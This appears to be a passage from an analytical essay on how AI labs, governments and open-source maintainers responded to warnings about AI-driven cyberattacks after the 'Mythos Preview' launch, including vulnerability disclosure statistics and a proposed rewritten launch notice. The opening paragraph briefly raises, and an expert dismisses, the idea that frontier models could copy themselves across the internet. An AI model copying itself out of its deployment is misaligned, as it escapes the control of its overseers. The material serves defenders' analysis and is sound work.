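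Others quoted by Johnson accepted that the danger was real but thought known methods could manage it. Matt Hartman, a former senior CISA official, wanted companies to monitor their agents, restrict what they can do and watch for unusual behaviour, accepting some loss of speed and capability. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne took the hacks seriously but complained that people were using cybersecurity as an excuse for "AI doomer arguments". Matt Tait, who once worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, dismissed the idea that Anthropic's best models could copy themselves across the internet, because those models need machines found almost only in data centres.

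On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

These notices support both sides on different points. The labs had warned that AI would make attacks cheaper and more frequent, and this happened within about five months of the Mythos launch. Anyone who dismissed that warning as marketing in April lost useful time. But the NCSC also said that the attacks were not new in kind, only faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all those it had seen. That agrees with what Hartman and Guerrero-Saade had argued. People who prepared only for a model that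 finds unknown flaws in every major browser may therefore have prepared for the wrong threat.

Amodei's 12-month prediction runs until September 2027. If no swarm appears by then, critics will be able to cite it alongside GPT-2 as another overstated warning, even if the general warning about cheaper attacks was right.

Sceptical experts who wrongly tell defenders to relax should lose credibility too. Johnson's interviewees mostly avoided this mistake by recommending specific precautions, which would have helped against the attacks that followed.

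### Measuring defenders' trust

Nobody seems to have measured defenders' trust in AI labs over time. The published reactions to Mythos Preview come from people who chose to comment, many of them with something to sell, and no earlier survey of the same people exists for comparison. It is therefore impossible to say whether GPT-2, the espionage report or the Mythos launch lowered trust, or by how much. Schneier and Marcus grew more critical, but two well-known commentators aren't a representative sample of security teams.

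A regular survey would be the simplest remedy. Every three months, researchers could ask the same few hundred security chiefs how likely they thought specific claims by specific labs were to be true, and what they had done in response. Comparing answers from before and after an overstated announcement would show whether trust fell, whether it recovered, and whether one company's mistake reduced trust in the others. Because trust and action often diverged in the notification experiments, the survey would also have to include records of what the teams fixed.

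Data that may already exist could show whether OpenSSL's 2022 notice of a critical flaw changed how quickly organisations patched. The notice affected only those running version 3.0, and those on the older 1.1.1 had no critical flaw to prepare for. A scanning company could compare how quickly each group installed OpenSSL's fixes before and after the notice. If the version 3.0 group slowed down and the other didn't, that would be good evidence of a cry-wolf effect among professionals. The groups may differ in other ways, since organisations with newer software may also patch faster, but the records from before the notice would help to allow for that.

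The randomised experiment on a security company's customers, outlined earlier, could also test the effect of a lab's record if a random half of the messages mentioned an earlier overstated warning. This would measure the effect of a reminder, which is probably smaller than that of having wasted a week on the earlier warning.

Researchers would also have to identify the warnings that prevented harm. They could compare organisations that took the recommended precautions with similar ones that didn't. If only the second group suffered attacks, the warning was right and the precautions worked, and if neither group did, the warning was probably false or early. After emergencies, California requires a public report on what happened, which decisions officials made and whether their actions worked. A lab could publish a similar report a year after each capability disclosure, listing its predictions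 and what happened. Somebody else should compare the organisations, because the lab would have a motive to credit its warning for every attack that never came.

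## From a warning to work defenders can do

Governments and AI companies warned defenders about AI-driven attacks during 2026. Officials met privately with bank chiefs, security agencies published an advisory, and more than 100 companies signed an open letter. Anthropic also gave some organisations its model or reports of flaws its models had found. Only the model and the reports led to repairs that outsiders can count, so their effects are much easier to judge.

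### A meeting at the Treasury

On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of some of the largest US banks to the Treasury at short notice. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) names the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. Its unnamed sources said the officials wanted the banks to know about the risks and take precautions, but the sources mentioned no specific measures or deadline. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

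Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026), published five weeks later, describes banks with access to the model facing several hundred to thousands of flaws ranked low to moderate. They were fixing some within days that might previously have waited weeks, and expected to take systems offline more often. *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jamie Dimon, who runs JPMorgan, thought his bank had "hundreds of people doing it full time". It also reports that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had postponed some cybersecurity examinations to give the largest banks time for the work. The postponements were probably more useful than a second warning, because they freed staff who would otherwise have been preparing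 for examiners.

It is hard to say how much of this the meeting caused. Most of the banks whose chiefs Bessent and Powell invited also had Mythos Preview, so they had both a warning and a list of their own flaws. Dimon couldn't attend, but JPMorgan, one of Anthropic's launch partners, still assigned hundreds of people. Smaller banks would make a better test. Reuters reported that they found the model too expensive and lacked the computing power to use it, but that the larger banks were sharing what they had learned. It didn't report how much the smaller banks then fixed.

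The warning spread beyond the people in the room. Within eight days, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had published a memo on the meeting, *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), which described the model as a risk for all companies. Later, on 5 May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that financial companies and others had six to 12 months to fix their software before Chinese models caught up with Mythos, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Slash Patch Times as Anthropic’s Mythos Exposes Security Gaps*.

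### Urgent advice without a target

On 22 June the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, addressed company leaders and boards. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) recommends removing unnecessary access and outside connections, patching faster, dealing with unsupported systems, restricting who can log in to critical systems, and rehearsing the response to a break-in. The officials' only comment on timing was "The timeline is not years, it is months."

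The advice was sound, and it covered the kind of basic practice that would have stopped nearly all the AI-assisted attacks the NCSC saw that autumn. But the officials called the measures "not new", and a board that has heard them for ten years may assume its staff already follow them. An outsider can't tell whether a company has failed to "accelerate patching processes". The directive that CISA issued to federal agencies the same month included a three-day limit for the most dangerous flaws, which an auditor can check. A board could set its own target by asking how long the company typically takes to patch internet-facing systems, then telling staff to halve that time by a certain date.

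The agencies were independent of the labs and had nothing to sell, but they didn't confirm any lab's claim, name a model, or cite a test. A reader who already doubted Anthropic would have learned that six senior officials were worried, but not what had convinced them.

The open letter contained even less that defenders could check, with no dates beyond "the coming months" and no amounts of money. OpenAI published it on 27 August with more than 100 signatories, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026), and TechInformed later counted more than 150 organisations. The letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, is addressed to every organisation, security companies, governments and AI labs. The signatories asked every organisation to make cyber defence an immediate priority for its leaders, fix its highest-risk weaknesses and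 check that the fixes worked. Where patching would interrupt an essential service, they asked staff to add other protections and test them.

Some of those gaps were easy to fill. The signatories wanted AI labs to provide "significant funding" and access to models for hospitals, water utilities and others with small budgets. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, so the request was partly addressed to them, and they could have stated what they would give and by when. Without such a commitment, signing required little of them. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026) lists technology companies, banks, insurers and security vendors among the signatories. The banks' signatures are probably the most informative, because banks mainly buy security products and several had tried Mythos Preview themselves.

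The predicted rise in attacks began within weeks, which supports the forecast but doesn't show whether anybody prepared because of the letter. The signatories suggested good measures of progress for security companies, including how many organisations each company had protected and how quickly it had contained attacks. To use these measures, somebody would have to publish figures from before and after the letter.

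### Worry and budgets

Surveys give a rough idea of whether these warnings changed spending. Greenberg's *9 in 10 Cyber Leader Think Mythos Will Increase Cyber Risk* describes a June poll of 141 professionals at a London trade show, conducted by the British security company CybaVerse. Nearly all expected models like Mythos to increase the danger. The sample is small, and CybaVerse has a commercial interest in the result because it sells cyber protection.

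Budgets had barely moved by September, when the advisory firm IANS published a survey of 500 US security executives. Of those surveyed, 55% had kept their budgets flat or cut them (Muncaster, 2026, *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline*). Overall spending still grew 5%, compared with 4% a year earlier (Jones, 2026, *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending*), because a minority raised their budgets a good deal. IANS found that the owners' willingness to invest in security and the company's finances mattered most to budgets. Some companies had presumably also set their 2026 budgets before April, so the 2027 figures will be a better test.

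Spending within those budgets did change. AI was a priority for new money at 69% of the companies, and software rose from 29% to 35% of the average security budget. The Information's *AI Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets* reports that buyers at large companies significantly raised planned spending on models that detect vulnerabilities. These models could make the backlog worse if they find more flaws than staff can fix. But the AI category also includes tools that automate routine security work, and 91% of the executives said AI was making their teams more productive. None of these figures measure whether companies patched faster.

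Alspach (2026), *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management*, quotes consultants who described a bigger change. Kathryn Hall of the security firm Optiv said that "boardrooms are now listening", though progress varied a lot between clients. Jason Lewkowicz of Accenture estimated that about 80% of these conversations were at first about patching faster, and that about the same share were now about rethinking the whole approach. He was speaking from memory and his firm sells that rethinking, but he and Hall had seen inside many companies. Their accounts fit the IANS figures if the warnings got security chiefs a hearing more often than a larger budget.

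### Companies with the model

The partners in Project Glasswing had a specific task, using Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws, but no common deadline. The flaws they disclose normally get CVE numbers, so outsiders can count them.

Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London did this in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) for 13 companies, the 12 launch partners (counting Anthropic) and IBM, which joined in May. He compared them with 267 Chinese firms from six months before the launch to six months after. Anthropic doesn't allow companies based in or controlled from China or Russia to use its models, so none of these firms could obtain Mythos Preview. Mosk measured how much more disclosures grew at the Glasswing firms than at the others, which removes the effect of anything that raised disclosures equally in both groups. Including Russian firms, which publish few CVEs,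 added only ten vulnerabilities and didn't change the result.

Before the launch, a Glasswing firm disclosed about 29 vulnerabilities a month. That number rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or roughly 36 more a month. Disclosures of high-impact vulnerabilities rose by about 150%. Mosk counts any flaw whose potential damage scores above the median as high-impact, so many of these flaws would not count as critical.

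The extra flaws don't seem to have been old reports that companies had held back. The typical time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the entry fell from 75 days to 22. Flaws credited to the companies' own teams rose from about four to 32 per company each month.

Mosk also checked whether the extra work slowed repairs. He used flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' reports to vendors and records the dates. Glasswing firms fixed these about as fast as before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which had no access to the model, still typically shipped fixes for Glasswing flaws within a day.

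These figures leave out flaws that haven't been fixed or disclosed yet, which could be most flaws. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within about a month, but Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 firms. Repairs may be stuck at an earlier stage, when a company has a long list of findings and hasn't yet decided what to do with them.

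### Fewer attacks, or just more flaws?

The study's most encouraging result is that the share of flaws attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by about 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, from 1.4%, a drop of about two-thirds. But the share could have fallen because firms disclosed more flaws, not because attackers exploited fewer. Before the launch, the 13 firms together disclosed about 380 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them, or 1.7%, within three months. If the firms disclosed twice as many and attackers still exploited 6.5, the share would halve.

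Mosk thinks this is mostly what happened. The number of exploited flaws didn't change relative to 26 large companies outside China, and he calls the fall in the share "suggestive rather than established". His counts rule out a doubling of attacks but not a smaller rise or fall. The results suggest that attackers made little use of the additional flaws in their first three months. This is reassuring, since a surge in advisories could have given attackers many more targets.

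The comparison with Chinese firms has weaknesses. Five companies, several of them router makers, account for about two-thirds of the Chinese flaws. Chinese law also requires vendors to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what they may share abroad. The gap between Glasswing and the Chinese firms was also fairly small in the first two months. Mosk found no sign that China had tightened its rules around the launch, and no effect when testing a false launch date a year earlier. Glasswing disclosures rose only about 40% relative to those of the 26 large non-Chinese companies. That comparison stops in May, before some of those companies may have gained access.

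The later growth is harder to attribute to Mythos Preview alone. In June Anthropic began selling a guarded version to ordinary customers, but still not in China or Russia, so by the summer Mosk was partly measuring the advantage of being able to buy American AI. Outside researchers, who never had Mythos Preview, also reported about three times as many flaws in the Glasswing firms' products as before, perhaps helped by public models or the publicity.

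Some of the benefit may have reached companies without access. After the launch, researchers who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the code of other vendors outside China. Mosk warns that part of the decline may continue an earlier trend.

The study provides little evidence about framing, because it measures access and not belief. The partners had the model, free credits to run it and their own code to run it on, and they might have done the same work after a one-line email. The study also covers only the fixes that vendors released, not whether customers installed them. A hospital that installed none of Microsoft's 2026 updates would have remained exposed to the flaws they fixed.

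### Forty-five reports for curl

Most open-source projects will never be Glasswing partners, but they can sign up for OSS-Scanner, a free Anthropic service that searches their code and sends them what it finds. The maintainers of curl joined at the end of October, months after a single scan by Mythos Preview had found one minor vulnerability. On 5 November, OSS-Scanner emailed them 45 claimed vulnerabilities, which Stenberg's team cut to five, and 23 ordinary bugs.

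Unlike a general warning, each report named a specific fault and came with a way to reproduce it, according to Stenberg, and many included a suggested patch. He mentions no deadline. He filed the reports as public issues over several days so they wouldn't overwhelm his colleagues. Of the 41 that identified real problems, 11 were still open when he wrote about them later in the month, so curl had dealt with about 30 in a few weeks, a clearer result than any of the meetings or letters produced.

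It is less clear that the work was worth doing first. Anthropic had rated 44 of the findings low severity and one medium. Stenberg thought the reports were high quality but called far too many things vulnerabilities. About 80% were ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl had received earlier in the year, and they described problems no user had ever run into. He also found the reports much too long. A few of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but his team more often had to write its own. One report had the problem backwards, and its patch would have created the vulnerability it described.

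Stenberg wrote that the project may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial. A warning can be specific and checkable and still wear out the people who receive it. Anthropic could fix much of this with little effort by sending the five findings most likely to be vulnerabilities first, in half a page each, and listing the rest as bugs.

### Rewriting the launch claim

Anthropic couldn't send every defender a list of the flaws in their own systems on launch day, but it could have made its general claim easier to act on. The table shows the claim that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, rewritten as a notice dated 7 April. Square brackets mark facts that Anthropic would have had to supply.

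| Field | What the notice could have said | Can the public record fill it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Mythos Preview has found thousands of flaws that we think are serious and that the software's makers didn't know about. Contractors have checked 198 reports, and we estimate the total from those. | Yes, as an estimate. By November reviewers had confirmed about 6,000 findings from Anthropic's models, but it is unclear how many were serious. |
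| Test conditions | The model searched source code with little human help. On OpenBSD, about 1,000 runs cost under $20,000 and gave several dozen findings. Overall it searched [number] projects, at a cost of [amount], and raised [number] false alarms. | Partly. By 22 May Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, but the total cost is missing. |
| Comparison | On the same code and with the same budget, Opus 4.6 found [number] flaws and a fuzzer found [number]. | No. Later outside tests compared models on other tasks. |
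| Confirmer | [Names], whom we pay, checked the 198 reports. The software's maintainers have fixed the three flaws we describe. | Partly on launch day, when the contractors were unnamed. By November six outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings. |
| Who is exposed | Anyone who uses a major operating system or browser. We can't name most of the products until patches exist. | Partly. By 2 November maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported. |
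| Action | Turn on automatic updates, install patches sooner, and search your own code with a model already on sale. | Yes. |
| Deadline | Finish by 7 October 2026. We expect other companies to match this model between then and October 2027. | Yes, as a forecast without a probability. |
| Next update | By 6 July 2026, with the number of flaws confirmed, patched and withdrawn. | Yes. Anthropic had promised a report within 90 days, and published a first update on 22 May. |

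Most of the notice needed no new research. Anthropic had already published the advice and the 198 reviews in its technical post, used its launch page to promise a report, and given the forecast in an interview with Axios. An administrator would have had to read all three to find this information. Someone at a small hospital, with no security team to summarise a long report, could read the notice in two minutes and forward it to the director.

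Anthropic could have run the missing comparison on OpenBSD by giving Opus 4.6 the same budget, for at most another $20,000. The result would have answered the objection that Khlaaf and others raised for months, and if the older model had found nearly as much, defenders would have learned that attackers could already do the same. Anthropic had a better excuse for leaving the exposure field vague while most of the flaws were unpatched.

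The deadline was slightly late. Attacks began to rise in September, and the attackers often used cheap open models less capable than Mythos Preview. But a published date lets readers see that a forecast was wrong and by how much, which a phrase like "months, not years" does not.

The action field still needs numbers, because "install patches sooner" is no more testable than the Five Eyes advice. In April, Anthropic could have used one of the deadlines CISA had already set for federal agencies. By the summer, it could have revised the notice to recommend CISA's three-day deadline for the most dangerous flaws and to tell federal agencies that they were already obliged to meet it. The notification experiments suggest that an obligation like this prompts more repairs than stronger adjectives do.

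No one has tested a notice like this on defenders, and its main weakness is that it can't point to a fault on the reader's own machines. Anthropic could correct that over time by reissuing the notice whenever a vendor releases a patch, with the product, affected versions and CVE number in the exposure field. A security team could then check its inventory for them, as it would with any other advisory.
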